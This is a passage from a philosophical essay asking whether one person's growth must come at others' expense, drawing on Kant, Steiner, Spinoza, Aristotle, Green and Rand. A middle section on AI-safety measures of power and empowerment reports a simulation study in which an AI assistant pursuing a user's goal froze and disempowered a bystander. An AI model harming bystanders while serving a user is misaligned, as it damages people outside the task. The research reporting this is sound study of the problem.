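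Some harmless plans are harder cases for the test. Course notes from Pomona College, drawing on the Kant scholar Henry Allison, give the example of someone who plans to play tennis at ten on Sunday mornings because the courts are not crowded then. If everyone did this, the courts would be full, so the plan works only because others do something else. *False Negatives of the Categorical Imperative* (*Mind*, 2015) argues that Kantians can deal with such examples by stating or testing the maxims properly. One method is to add a suitable condition, so the tennis player's maxim might become "I will play at ten if the courts are free then." The article argues that such repairs do not let bad maxims through elsewhere.

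Ada could adopt a similar condition: "I will take whatever water the others leave." This harms nobody if the other nine are content with modest shares. But if all ten farmers adopt this maxim and want as much water as they can get, the maxim doesn't determine who should get it. The condition works for tennis because most people don't insist on playing at ten, but maximizers want every available unit.

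Freyenhagen's example of a scarce good is a front seat on a bus. Segregation laws in the American South barred Black passengers from these seats, and people such as Rosa Parks resisted. The maxim "I will always sit at the front" fails the test because a bus doesn't have enough front seats for everyone. Kantians reply that the real maxim was to oppose unjust institutions by permissible means. Freyenhagen objects that this maxim is too abstract to help, since Parks also needed to know whether sitting at the front was one of the permissible means.

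### Maxims made to pass

The opposite problem is that a bad maxim can pass the test because it is described narrowly. Freyenhagen imagines a footballer, based on Eric Cantona, who kicks an abusive fan. His maxim specifies the player's nationality, club and shirt number, along with the fan, the stadium and the date, so it can apply only once, and making it a law would not undermine anything. Similarly, Ada could write a maxim that applies only to farmers with a red gate on the river's third bend.

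Kantians usually answer that a maxim has to be sincere. Ada would take the water even if her gate were green, so the colour of the gate is not part of the policy she acts on. This requirement rules out most tailored maxims, but not the strong agent's. A powerful Ada may sincerely hold the maxim "I will take whatever I can hold against everyone else", since she would give up the plan if she lost her guards.

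The German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel raised a more fundamental objection in the *Philosophy of Right*, where he called Kant's principle an empty formalism. He argued that a world without property involves no contradiction, so theft is contradictory only if we already assume that property should exist. On this view, the test condemns Ada's taking only because it assumes that the valley's farmers should have secure water rights.

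Korsgaard replies that Kant does not need to assume this, because the contradiction lies in the agent's own plan. Ada intends to hold water securely while willing a law under which nobody can, even though a valley without secure holdings is not itself contradictory. This answers Hegel on the taking maxim, but it does not show that the valley's existing water rights are fair. Kant defended property separately and judged conflicts over external things by a different standard, his universal principle of right.

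Hegel also pointed out that a man can keep a deposit without contradiction if he stops regarding it as someone else's property. Ada may sincerely think of the river as unclaimed, while Ben thinks of part of it as his. Kantians such as Barbara Herman accept that people need some moral training before they can describe a situation properly. Freyenhagen asks how much the test then adds, since someone who already describes the water as Ben's hardly needs it to know that she shouldn't take the water. Kantians answer that the test still helps people who tend to talk themselves out of what they know. It helps less when two farmers honestly disagree about whose water it is, a common kind of dispute when resources are scarce.

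### Whether people ask "What if everybody did that?"

Psychologists have tested whether ordinary people reason this way. In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) told participants about a lake where twenty vacationers fish sustainably. A new hook lets each vacationer catch many more fish. If fewer than three people use it, nothing bad happens, but if more than seven do, the fish population collapses. One vacationer, John, wants to use the hook and knows nobody else will. In one version, nobody else is interested. In the other, all nineteen other vacationers would like to use it but have decided not to because they worry about sustainability.

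John's action has the same harmless effect in both versions, yet 76% of participants found it acceptable when nobody else was interested, compared with 44% when everybody was. These figures come from 608 people, not counting almost 400 who failed control questions. In a second experiment with 250 people, all the other vacationers were interested but personally committed to traditional fishing. John's action was acceptable to 93% of participants when no amount of use could harm the fish, and to 51% when widespread use would destroy them. A norm against the hook could not easily explain this difference, because the other vacationers behaved identically in both versions.

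Another experiment bears on the strong agent. John now runs a tour boat and wants to use a new motor oil that would kill the fish if everyone used it. His business does not depend on fish, so he would still profit. In a separate group of participants, 90% thought that John would be no less likely to achieve his goal if everyone used the oil. On Korsgaard's reading, there is no practical contradiction. Even so, acceptance fell from 71% when nobody else was interested in the oil to 42% when everyone was. Participants seem to have considered what universal use would do to everyone on the lake, including people whose losses would not harm John. This suggests that people who reason this way would not excuse Ada just because she has guards. The result is evidence of how people judge, but it does not settle whether they judge correctly or what Kant meant.

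Many people did not reason this way. When Levine and colleagues varied the number of interested vacationers for each participant, 55% found John's action acceptable every time and 18% never did. The remaining 27% changed their answers, and their approval fell mostly when the number of interested people became large enough to do harm. The researchers also told similar stories to children aged 4 to 11, including one about a boy who wants to take a stone from a path for his collection. In judging the first story they heard, children were more likely to accept the act when nobody else wanted to do it. Most of those who heard both versions gave the same answer to both.

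The researchers think people imagine everyone feeling free to do something, rather than everyone doing it. If the test were whether everyone could do it, becoming a dentist would be wrong, since society would collapse if everyone became one. For self-expansion, this makes a permission to grow easier to universalize than a duty to grow. A permission lets farmers who are content with a modest share stop there, while a duty to maximize growth would make their contentment a moral failing.

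## Which measures of growth are zero-sum

So far, Ada has grown at Ben's expense because the river example assumes that only water limits growth and that the amount of water is fixed. Whether growth in general comes at others' expense depends on how one measures it. A situation is constant-sum if the gains of all parties always add up to the same total. It is zero-sum if that total is zero, so that whatever one party wins, the others lose. If growth were zero-sum, no amount of invention or goodwill would let all ten farmers grow at once. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed a few measures of growth that are precise enough to check whether they are zero-sum.

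### Freedom as control of physical things

The political philosopher Hillel Steiner holds that nobody can raise or lower the total freedom in a group of people. He calls this the "Law of Conservation of Liberty" in his book *An Essay on Rights*. *Comments on Hillel Steiner's Essay on Rights* (Bleeding Heart Libertarians, 1996) reviews the book in detail.

Steiner counts a person as unfree to do something only if someone else's action makes it physically impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* explains that threats therefore do not make anyone unfree. A robber who demands "Your money or your life!" leaves his victim free to keep the money, though the victim will lose many freedoms if the robber carries out the threat.

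Every action needs physical things, if only a place to stand. *Escape from Leviathan and the Nature of Liberty* (2006) attributes to Steiner the view that someone who is free to act either possesses the things the act requires or would possess them if she tried. Two people cannot both possess the same thing in this sense at the same time. So if Ada is free to run a particular unit of water onto her field at noon on Tuesday, Ben is not free to run it onto his. Steiner similarly says that Boris Becker and John McEnroe were both free to compete at Wimbledon in 1990, but cannot both have been free to win.

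New goods don't change the result, because they bring new unfreedoms. Steiner thinks that being able to fetch a beer from the refrigerator doesn't make people today freer than the citizens of classical Athens, since there are now also many refrigerators that their owners won't let anyone else open.

One simple measure of each farmer's freedom in the valley is the share of the water she controls. If the ten farmers divide 100 units equally, each controls 10 and is shut out of the other 90. If a reservoir raises the yield to 120, each controls 12 and is shut out of 108. Everyone has more water, but each farmer's share is still a tenth, and the ten shares always add up to one.

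On this measure, then, growth is rival at every level of supply. The total version of self-expansion also gives no guidance, because every arrangement of the valley has the same total. Similarly, the 1996 review points out that Steiner, in his theory of rights, never has to answer people who would invade the liberty of a few to increase the liberty of all, because total liberty cannot increase.

### Whether two people can have the same freedom

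The review objects that two people sometimes have the same freedom. Becker and McEnroe were each free to concede their match, although they could not both concede it. Neither made it impossible for the other to concede, so by Steiner's own definition neither was unfree to do so. Similarly, a passenger can be free to take a bus seat simply because nobody else is going to take it. If the ten farmers want only modest shares and some water runs past unused, all ten are free in this ordinary sense to take the next unit.

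Ian Carter, a former student of Steiner's who wrote a book on measuring freedom, also rejects the conservation law. In the interview *Grounding Equal Freedom* (Carter and Costella, 2021), he says that several things can change total freedom, including how people understand property rights, how scarce things are, and how inclined people are to cooperate and to use resources up. For example, if Ben burns the valley's only footbridge for firewood, nobody can cross there any more, and it is hard to see who has gained the freedom that the others lost.

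Cooperation is a more difficult case. The encyclopedia describes Carter's view that a person's overall freedom depends on which combinations of actions are open to her. Suppose Ben threatens to wreck Ada's gate on Monday if she opens it on Sunday. She can still open it on either day, but not on both. If Ben drops the threat, she gains that combination, and he apparently loses nothing, because he could still wreck the gate if he changed his mind. Steiner could answer, as he does about Wimbledon, that Ada's opening the gate on both days and Ben's wrecking it cannot both happen, so she and Ben cannot both be free to do these things. The disagreement is over whether being free to do something means that nobody *will* prevent it or that nobody *could*. Most people seem to use "free" in the first sense, and in that sense total freedom can rise.

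Carter thinks Steiner holds on to the law because he wants a theory of justice that makes no claims about what is good for people. If the total could change, a theory that required only equal freedom would give no reason to prefer a great deal of freedom for everyone to very little. To justify that preference, Steiner would have to say that freedom is good. Carter accepts that it is and suggests that justice may require the greatest equal freedom. His explanation of Steiner's motives doesn't show that the law is false, but it does suggest that the law appeals partly because it supports other parts of his theory.

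### The abolition of slavery

Abolition in the United States is a natural test of the conservation law because it looks like an obvious increase in freedom. About 12 percent of the population gained much more control over their own labour. But in *Libertarianism and Liberty, Part 3*, the philosopher Matt Zwolinski points out that slave owners lost the freedom to force people to work, and to restrain and beat them, without the law interfering. He is glad they lost these freedoms, but he thinks an unjust freedom is still a freedom.

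To find out whether the total rose, one would have to subtract the owners' losses from the former slaves' gains, and Zwolinski doubts that there is a unit for this. He borrows an example from Will Kymlicka, who compared London with communist Albania. Albanians lacked basic civil liberties but had few traffic lights. If every stop at a red light counts as one restriction and every denied vote as another, Londoners might be less free.

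Steiner's unit of freedom is control over a particular thing at a particular time. By this measure, former slaves gained exactly the control over their own bodies that their owners lost, so abolition left total freedom unchanged. Steiner can still oppose slavery because he believes everyone has a right to equal freedom, and slavery distributes freedom about as unequally as possible. His *How Free* (1983) finds a hint of the idea that freedom is only redistributed in Karl Marx, who wrote in 1842 that press freedom exists even under censorship, because the censor exercises it every day.

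Others change the measure. In *Responding to Zwolinski on Freedom*, the libertarian J. C. Lester replies that abolition took away the owners' license, not their liberty. He adds that the size of a loss of freedom depends on how much the infringement matters to the victim. On this view, abolition was plainly a net gain in freedom.

Carter has general objections to both moves. If freedom means not having one's rights violated, nobody can defend those rights by saying they make people freer. Weighting each freedom by its importance measures how valuable people's options are, which is worth knowing but differs from how much freedom they have.

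The test therefore does not refute Steiner, but it shows that his law depends on counting an owner's control over another person's body in the same way as that person's own control over it. For control over other people, the zero-sum result is convincing, because the owner commands exactly what the slave does not. Hobbes in one place defined power as the excess of one person's over another's, which makes it zero-sum by arithmetic. If Ada's power is her strength minus Ben's, and Ben's power is his strength minus hers, the two always add up to zero.

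Power can also mean being able to do what one intends. *Scarcity, Conflict, Desire* (1988), a Harvard dissertation, argues that if this is the primary meaning, everyone's power can increase at once, in principle and to some extent in practice. It uses Nietzsche to represent the hypothesis that the goods people most desire come at someone else's expense, and Marx's communism to represent the hypothesis that everyone can gain power without oppressing anyone. It also concedes that scarcity, conflict, and people who want power for its own sake could make a universal increase impossible in practice, even if the idea is logically coherent.

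### POWER over many possible goals

Researchers in AI safety have tried to define mathematically the ability to do what one intends. They call this measure POWER, in capitals to distinguish it from the ordinary word. An agent's POWER is the best reward it could expect to get, averaged over the many goals it might have. *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (Stavrianos, 2021) extends the measure to several agents.

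When several agents act at once, what each can achieve depends on the others. Stavrianos gives the example of a team project. Your teammates might do exactly what you want, or they might sabotage you, but usually they are pursuing goals of their own. He therefore holds everyone else's strategy fixed and asks how well you could do in response. In words, the definition is:

POWERᵢ(σ) = the average, over player *i*'s possible goals, of the highest reward that *i* could expect by choosing any action while the others follow σ

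Here σ stands for the strategies of all the players. A strategy is a rule for choosing actions, and it may leave some choices to chance. σ is a Nash equilibrium if no player could do better by changing only her own strategy.

Stavrianos and Turner's theorem concerns constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards always add up to some constant *c*. In such a game:

POWER₁(σ) + POWER₂(σ) + … + POWERₙ(σ) ≥ *c*

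The two sides are equal exactly when σ is a Nash equilibrium.

A player's POWER is the most reward she could expect against the others' strategies, so it is at least as much as she actually expects, and equal to it only if she is already playing a best response. The rewards all the players actually expect add up to *c*, so their POWER adds up to at least *c*, and to exactly *c* only if everyone is playing a best response. When one player makes a mistake, the lost reward counts toward both her POWER, because she could correct the mistake, and her opponent's, because the opponent can profit from it.

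For example, in matching pennies, Ada and Ben each show one side of a coin. Ada gets 1 and Ben gets −1 if the sides match, and the rewards are reversed if they differ, so *c* is 0. Each player has only one goal, so there is nothing to average. If both always show heads, Ada already gets 1, the most she can get, and Ben gets −1 but could get 1 by switching to tails. Each therefore has POWER 1, and the sum is 2, even though they can never both win. If each instead shows heads half the time at random, neither can change their expected reward of 0, so each has POWER 0. The sum then equals *c*, and the players are in equilibrium.

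In an intermediate case, Ben still mixes evenly but Ada shows heads three times out of four. Her POWER is 0, because nothing she does can beat an even mix. Ben's is 0.5, because he could always show tails and win three times out of four. If Ada improves her play by switching to an even mix, her own POWER stays at 0 and Ben's falls to 0. Stavrianos later explained the theorem by saying that playing better does nothing for your own POWER but takes away other players' chances to exploit you. He and Turner suggest that POWER becomes scarcer as agents become smarter and stop missing opportunities.

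One reader said the result seemed "pretty obvious", since playing better at a constant-sum game leaves the other players less room to get what they want. Turner replied that it had not been obvious to him, because he had expected the sum to be the same for every set of strategies. The case of two players who always show heads disproves this. He was also pleased to have proved the result with the same notion of power he had used for single agents. The reader then realized that POWER measures how well each player could do if no other player changed strategy, and became somewhat more interested.

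The theorem assumes that the players' rewards have a constant sum, which is what a critic who raises the rivalry objection to self-expansion needs to establish. Stavrianos and Turner also proposed a broader principle, that one agent's gain in POWER *tends* to reduce other agents' POWER, but they left the general case to later research.

Growth need not be constant-sum even when the river is fixed. In the earlier case, where growth is the square root of water, total growth depends on how the farmers divide the river. Growth is still rival, because moving one unit from Ben to Ada, starting from equal shares, raises her growth by about 0.154 and lowers his by about 0.162. A critic can therefore argue that the farmers' aims conflict without claiming that their gains and losses balance exactly.

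The other extreme is games in which all players receive the same reward. Stavrianos and Turner suspected that all players in such games could have their maximum POWER at once. This is right only if the players coordinate well. Suppose Ada and Ben must repair a canal together, and each gets 2 if they both come on Tuesday, 1 if they both come on Monday, and 0 if they come on different days. If both come on Monday, neither can do better by changing days alone, so each has POWER 1. If both come on Tuesday, each has POWER 2. Both arrangements are Nash equilibria, but total POWER is 2 on Monday and 4 on Tuesday. Poor coordination is what limits their POWER here, and one person's gain doesn't reduce the other's POWER.

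### Empowerment

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, review work on a measure that A. S. Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005. An agent's empowerment is how much influence its actions could have on what it will later observe. It is meant to explain why people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even when they have no bottle to open. Formally, if *A* is the agent's action and *S* is what its sensors register afterwards, then:

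empowerment = the maximum of *I*(*S*; *A*) over all ways of choosing *A*

The mutual information *I*(*S*; *A*) is the average number of bits that the observation carries about the action. If chance plays no part, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes the agent can bring about and tell apart. For example, an agent on a grid might be able to step in four directions or stay put. In the open it can reach five squares in one move, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. In a corner it can reach only three, which gives about 1.6 bits.

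The agent must also be able to perceive the effects of its actions. In one simulation, standing near a movable box increased an agent's empowerment only if the agent could sense where the box was. An agent with no influence it can perceive has zero empowerment, which Salge and colleagues regard as equivalent to death.

When agents share an environment, each one's actions affect what the others can do and observe. Philippe Capdepuy studied what happens when every agent selfishly maximizes its own empowerment. As Salge and colleagues summarize his findings, some situations resemble zero-sum games, in which one agent can gain empowerment only if another loses it. In others, all the agents end up with high empowerment, and in still others they settle into complicated equilibria similar to Nash equilibria. As of 2013, researchers had no complete formal account of which situations lead to which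 result.

In one of Capdepuy's models, the agents need one another. They live on a grid and can sense only how many other agents lie in each direction. An agent alone in empty space always senses the same thing, so it can't detect any effect of its movements, while an agent in a dense crowd can't move at all. Agents that evolved to maximize their own empowerment therefore formed structures in which they were close to others but still had room to move. Ada's neighbours could likewise be both her competitors and part of what gives her actions effects she can detect.

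A simple example shows how the choice of measure matters. Suppose the river has four gates, each either open or shut, and that Ada and Ben control two each and can see all four. Each gate gives whoever controls it one bit of empowerment, so each farmer has 2 bits. If Ada takes over one of Ben's gates, she has 3 bits and he has 1. As long as the gates stay as they are, the contest is constant-sum. Now suppose a blacksmith refits every gate to have four positions. Each gate is then worth 2 bits, so if the farmers still control two gates each, both have 4 bits instead of 2. On the share measure used for Steiner's law, neither has grown, because each still controls half of the total.

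### Helping one person at another's expense

Helping one agent can also reduce another's empowerment. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) give the example of an AI assistant that keeps booking scarce meeting rooms for a manager, making it harder for her colleagues to arrange their own work. They simulated a user, a bystander and an assistant on a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. They trained the assistant either to maximize the user's empowerment or to work out the user's goal and help reach it. They then checked whether the bystander's actions had less influence on its future than they would with an assistant that acted at random.

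Across four sets of 100 random layouts, the assistant disempowered the bystander in 27% to 96% of cases, depending on its abilities and its objective. Many of these rates were close to one half, which is weak evidence of a systematic effect because the definition counts any loss at all. The differences between the two objectives are more informative. When the assistant could move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps, it disempowered the bystander in 96% of layouts when pursuing the user's inferred goal, but in only 27% when maximizing the user's empowerment. Yang and colleagues think the first kind of assistant froze the bystander to stop movements it treated as interference, whereas the second already expected the bystander to move around. Scarcity alone can't explain the difference, because the layouts and the assistant's abilities were the same.

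In a preliminary trial with 110 layouts, an assistant was trained to maximize the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment, much as the total version would require. In 106 of them, an assistant trained to maximize only the user's empowerment had disempowered the bystander. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached fewer goals, so some conflict remained. The layouts were small simulated worlds, and the bystander never learned to respond to the assistant's actions.

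Whether growth is rival therefore depends on what we measure and on how far the agents' goals conflict. A defender of self-expansion can reasonably reject Steiner's measure because better gates give everyone more control. But Ada and Ben still compete. With the new gates, Ada has 4 bits if she shares the river and 8 if she controls all of it. The blacksmith's work would be enough if she only had to grow, but her principle requires her to grow as far as she can, so she still has a reason to take Ben's gates, and each is now worth twice as much to her.

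## The reply that real growth is shared

As long as growth means control over the river, Ada has a reason to take Ben's gates. Several philosophers would say she has misunderstood her own growth. In their view, a person really grows by gaining something like understanding or good character, which takes nothing from anyone else. People who followed the universal version with this true idea of growth would then never get in one another's way. This reply is easy to accept when everyone has enough to live on, but less so when something that even wise and good people need runs short.

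### Spinoza's harmony of reasonable people

Spinoza's *Ethics* (1677) defends a principle very close to the universal version. Everything strives to persist in its own being, Spinoza argued, and this striving is its essence. Reason demands nothing contrary to nature, so it demands that each person seek what is really useful to him and preserve himself as far as he can. Spinoza knew that some readers considered such a principle "the foundation of impiety", and he set out to convince them that it leads people to be just and faithful. His argument runs roughly as follows:

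1. People act from their own nature only so far as they understand. Otherwise outside things push them about through passions such as envy and hatred.
2. Passions can set people against one another. Reason cannot, because it picks out what is good for human nature and therefore for every human being.
3. What the mind seeks when it reasons is understanding, and the highest thing it can understand is God, whom Spinoza defined as an absolutely infinite being.
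4. Everyone can have this knowledge equally, so the highest good is common to all.
5. Whoever seeks this good for himself will therefore want other people to have it too.

He concluded that people are most useful to one another when each most seeks what is useful to himself.

Spinoza saw that rival goods pose a difficulty. Suppose that Peter alone has something that Paul also loves. Paul may come to hate him, and they seem to be at odds because they are alike. Spinoza replied that their shared love would, by itself, strengthen the pleasure of both, and that they clash because they differ, since Peter thinks of the thing as his and Paul thinks of it as lost. That may describe their feelings fairly, but it doesn't remove the conflict, because if only one of them can have the thing, the other will always be in Paul's position.

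His better point was that when people's highest good can belong to only one person, they love to praise it but "fear to be believed". Ada keeps her principle quiet for the same reason, since every convert may open another gate. If she wanted understanding above all, she could recommend it to the whole valley and lose nothing.

Suppose Ada and Ben are both wise in Spinoza's sense, and a drought leaves enough water to keep only one of them alive. Spinoza held that the human body needs many other bodies to preserve it. He advised the wise man to enjoy food and drink in moderation, along with pleasures such as music and the theatre, so that body and mind stay capable of many things. Ada and Ben each need the water to go on understanding anything. If they follow reason, each will try to survive, and their aims will conflict even if neither hates the other.

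Spinoza could answer that nothing is more useful to Ada than another person who lives by reason. This gives her an excellent motive to share when the water will keep two people alive, but not when there is only enough for one. He also held that nothing belongs to anyone until people form a state and decide by common consent who owns what. But he thought people need a state only because passions rule them, and that people who lived by reason could all look after themselves without harming each other. The drought is a counterexample, since even two such people would need a rule for who gets the water.

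### Aristotle and the shortage of noble deeds

Aristotle reached a similar conclusion some two thousand years earlier, without Spinoza's theory of God and the passions. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he asked whether a person should love himself most. He observed that people use "lover of self" as a reproach for those who take the larger share of wealth, honours and bodily pleasures, which are the things people compete for. But he considered a man who always tries to act justly and temperately the truer lover of self, because such a man takes for himself the best thing there is. Aristotle argued that if everyone strained to do the noblest deeds, the community would be in perfect order and each person would have the greatest of goods.

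Such a man can even benefit from giving rival goods away. When he gives a friend money, the friend gains wealth and he gains nobility, which is worth more. If Ada thought this way, she could give Ben 5 units of water and consider herself better off.

However, opportunities for noble deeds can be scarce. Suppose a flood threatens the valley and somebody has to crawl out along the dam to close the main sluice. Ada and Ben are both brave, and each would gain by going, but only one person is needed. Aristotle partly anticipated this problem. He wrote that a good man may give up even an action to his friend, because it may be nobler to cause the friend's deed than to do it oneself. This works if only one of them thinks of it. If both do, they compete to be the one who gives way, which delays closing the sluice.

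One could reply that Ben did not make Ada less courageous by closing the sluice. That is true of courage as a trait, but Aristotle held that happiness is an activity, not something people have from the start like a piece of property. A brave person who never gets to act bravely therefore misses part of happiness. Aristotle also thought that prosperous people need others to benefit, so in a valley where everyone prospered, the generous would have too few people to help.

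A defender of Aristotle can accept these cases, since few people are worse off for a lack of emergencies. Ordinary rival goods are more of a problem. Aristotle recognized that wanting the same thing is not the same as agreeing. He wrote that citizens are of one mind when they want the same thing to go to the same people, as when rich and poor all want the best men to rule. The rival captains in Euripides' *Phoenician Women* are at odds because each wants to rule, much as Francis and Charles were at odds over Milan. Aristotle believed that good men avoid such quarrels because they wish for what is just, while bad men aim at more than their share. But then harmony among good men depends on an idea of what each one's share is, which the love of noble deeds doesn't supply.

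The life he admired also depended on other people's labour. Green observed in *Prolegomena to Ethics* (1883) that only a few could live the Greek ideal, and only by excluding everyone else.

### Green's one good without competition

T. H. Green, the Victorian idealist, thought that people had made two kinds of moral progress since the Greeks. They had come to recognize duties to more of humanity, and they had been forming a better idea of what is good. *Prolegomena to Ethics* compares a warrior who dies so that his tribe can win land from its neighbours with a missionary who dies carrying the gospel abroad. The warrior may be just as selfless, but he dies for something that one group can have only by keeping others out. Green concluded that the only good for which people cannot compete is the will to be good, which he described as a settled disposition to make the most and best of humanity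 in oneself and in others. He expected social life to remain a kind of war until people generally wanted such a character and each person's progress toward it helped everyone else.

Green was well aware of scarcity. He complained that society gave poor people the right to be left alone and then left them to fend for themselves in a competition that the weak could not win. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued for compulsory, state-funded primary schooling, wanted scholarships to open the universities to the working classes, and supported the Irish Land Act of 1881, meant to secure the property rights of peasant farmers.

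Henry Sidgwick, Green's schoolmate and friendly opponent, objected that self-development takes leisure, education and wealth, and that people do compete for these. In a letter that Schultz quotes in his review of *Perfectionism and the Common Good*, Sidgwick recalled that the ethical force of Green's book impressed him on first reading, but that on the second "my intellect could not put it together into a coherent whole". He added that it was probably better for young men to believe in Green's theory than in anything he could teach them. In *Green's Ethics*, an 1884 article in *Mind*, he asked what perfection the human spirit could aim at other than more knowledge, which Green had ranked too low to be his ideal.

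The objection leaves Green with an awkward choice about what perfection means. He counted the will to know what is true and the will to make what is beautiful as forms of goodness. If perfection requires knowing and making these things, it takes teachers, instruments and free time, and Ada's place on the hydrology course is one that Ben cannot have. If perfection is only the will to be good, Ada and Ben can both have it in full. But Ada may then be as perfect as anyone while remaining ignorant, poor and tired, and few people who want to expand their lives would say she had grown as far as she can.

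Even the narrower answer does not fully avoid the problem of scarcity. Green conceded that early people could not have reflected on virtue until they had some relief from the pressure of natural wants. He also said that part of having a good will is taking for oneself, and giving to others, what is *due* rather than what one is inclined to take. Two people with good wills don't fight over water partly because each has already agreed not to take more than a fair share. But Green admitted that the old formula of justice, "to each his own", is a poor guide until we know what belongs to each person. Ada and Ben could both be as good as he wished and still honestly disagree about how much of the water each is due.

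### Brink's defence

The American philosopher David Brink has tried to defend the central idea. In a 1997 article from which Schultz quotes, he argued that people's interests are interdependent "metaphysically, and not just causally". The connection is causal if Ben's schooling makes him a better canal engineer and Ada's fields benefit. Brink meant that, in addition, the good of the people Ada shares her life with is itself part of her own good. He drew on Plato's account of love, Aristotle's remark that a friend is another self, and Green's idea of a common good. If he is right, helping others is a reliable way for Ada to promote her own interests, even when they can't return the help.

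This answers Sidgwick only to the extent that people's growth overlaps. Suppose Ada and Ben have 20 units of water to divide, and each person's growth is the square root of the water he or she gets. If each cares only about his or her own growth, each wants all 20 units, so together they want 40. If each counts the other's growth as worth half as much as his or her own, each wants 16 units and would leave the other 4. Together they then want 32 units, which is still more than the 20 they have. They both want to divide the water equally only if each counts the other's growth fully, in which case both have adopted the total version.

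Theories that build virtue into a person's interests also face a more general doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone whose preferences all favour ignoring the plight of others and rest on no mistake. It seems implausible, and objectionably paternalistic, to insist that this person's welfare "really" lies in helping them. The person may have a duty to help, but it does not follow that helping would make them better off. The encyclopedia names Brink as more optimistic about such theories.

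The self-expansionist can dismiss part of this criticism, because growth need not depend on what a person wants. A lazy man's talents can grow even if he would rather they didn't. But if growth consists of several things, such as virtue, skill, health and range of options, a gain in virtue does not cancel a loss in the others. A woman who gives up her schooling so that her brother can have his may become a better person but be less capable as a result.

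### Rand's two applicants

The novelist Ayn Rand, an unapologetic egoist, extended the claim of harmony to jobs and money. Her essay *The "Conflicts" of Men's Interests* (1962), first printed in *The Objectivist Newsletter*, addresses a question that students of her philosophy often asked: if two men apply for the same job and only one can have it, isn't one man's gain the other's sacrifice?

Rand thought the question overlooked four things:

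- **Reality.** Wanting something doesn't prove that getting it would be in one's interest. A rational man first checks his desires against the facts and against his other goals.
- **Context.** He judges his interests over a lifetime. Both applicants need businesses that can offer jobs, and a business that could never find more than one applicant for a job would have to close. Their competition is therefore good even for the man who loses this time.
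- **Responsibility.** He may not simply wish for a job and leave it to others to make the job possible.
- **Effort.** Jobs and wealth do not exist in a fixed quantity, because people have to produce them. If the employer chooses rationally, the winner has earned the job, and the loser "never had any vested right" to it. He needs *a* job, but not this particular one.

The point about context is the most persuasive. People who lose one contest often have good reason to want contests of that kind to continue. But this establishes less than Rand wanted. Suppose that a working labour market is worth 20 units of growth to each of two applicants, and that the job they both want is worth a further 5. The winner gets 25 and the loser 20, and both are better off than without the market. If the employer had chosen the loser instead, he would have had 5 more and the winner 5 less, so their interests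 in the job conflict even though both have reason to support the market.

Rand answers that those 5 units were never his, so losing them is no sacrifice. Critics reply that she has either redefined "interest" or assumed that everyone's rights are already settled. In ordinary use, something can be in a person's interest even if he has no claim to it, as an undeserved inheritance would be for a poor man. If only what a man has earned counts as his interest, then honest people's interests cannot conflict, but this follows from the definition and adds nothing to what we know about jobs.

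A contest essay in The Objective Standard (2011), a journal sympathetic to Rand, makes the reliance on rights explicit. It argues that if people's interests conflicted, one man's right to pursue happiness would contradict another's, and that reality contains no contradictions. But a right to pursue something doesn't include a right to get it. Becker and McEnroe could both have a right to compete for the Wimbledon title, and each would still have an interest in the other losing.

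Rand's argument is weaker when applied to growth. Philosophers may dispute whether a job is in a man's interest, but whether it would teach him to design bridges is a question of fact. If it would, he learns less without it, however fairly the employer chose.

The argument also fits the river case badly. Rand said that all benefits have to be produced, which is largely true of jobs, but nobody produced the water. She advised people who can't meet the competition to choose another line of work, but that doesn't help a man dying of thirst. She also limited her claim to rational people in a free society, where rights are supposed to be secure. If Ada and Ben disagree about who owns the river, they have to settle that before her argument applies.

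### Shared ends and rival means

Spinoza, Aristotle and Green all describe an end that people can share, but people often can't share the means of reaching it. The Underground Thomist, a blog on natural law, calls a good strongly common if one person's gain is never another's loss, and gives the virtues as the best examples. The water that keeps Ada alive while she acquires the virtues is only weakly common. It is good for everyone, but a neighbour can divert it.

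The reply is still valuable because a person may be able to pursue a shared end without limit while using only a limited amount of rival means. In the earlier example, farmers could share the river if each took only 8 units of water, but they had to settle for a decent level of growth. Now suppose that 8 units keep a farmer fed, healthy and free to study in the evenings, and that any more would add nothing to her understanding. All ten could then try to understand as much as possible and still have no reason to fight. Spinoza's wise man, who enjoys moderate meals and the theatre, seems to live roughly like this.

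If a drought cuts the river to 60 units, the ten farmers are 20 units short. Non-rival knowledge can make up the difference. If Ada discovers a watering schedule that lets each farmer live just as well on 5 units, the ten need only 50. Because these farmers have no use for extra water, a discovery can end their conflict altogether, unlike in the earlier example of the gates.

How often real growth works this way is uncertain. Reading philosophy takes little besides time and food, but medicine and physics need laboratories, and a physicist who wants to learn as much as possible would always benefit from a bigger one. Sidgwick's point about leisure and education has most force here, because a good teacher who spends an hour with Ada can't spend it with Ben, unless the two can learn together.

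Trade helps even people who want more than they need. Suppose growth depends on crops, and that a unit of water produces two crops on Ada's land but only one on Ben's. Ben has 10 units and could grow 10 crops. If he sells the water to Ada for 15 crops, she grows 20, pays him and keeps 5, so each is 5 crops better off. Any price between 10 and 20 crops would benefit them both. But within that range, each extra crop for Ben is one fewer for Ada, and the bargain depends on Ben owning the water. If Ada owned it, she would keep all 20 crops and owe him nothing.

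None of this creates a second post of water-master, however rich the valley becomes. Green's best answer is that people wrongly associate greater capability with standing above others. He granted in *Prolegomena to Ethics* that the special qualities of command develop less as people come to treat one another as equals, but he believed that capacities for living and working together then develop further than they could before. Ada might find that a fair exchange and let Ben have the post. But if she still counts power over the valley as part of her growth, she will have to try to keep Ben from getting the post.

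## How everyone's pursuit of growth can leave each with less

If Ada and Ben both campaign for the post of water-master, only one can win, but both pay for their campaigns. Farmers who have to outspend one another for water are in the same position. Rivalry can therefore leave all ten farmers with less growth than if none of them had tried to maximize it, in addition to preventing them from all reaching their targets.

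### Two people who follow the principle perfectly

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) calls a theory directly collectively self-defeating when it is certain that, if all the members of some group follow it successfully, each will achieve the aims it gives him less well than if none of them had. People follow a theory successfully when they do the available act that best achieves those aims, so the loss doesn't come from mistakes. It doesn't come from bad character either, as when someone who thinks only of his own growth loses his friends. Parfit calls that kind of failure indirect.

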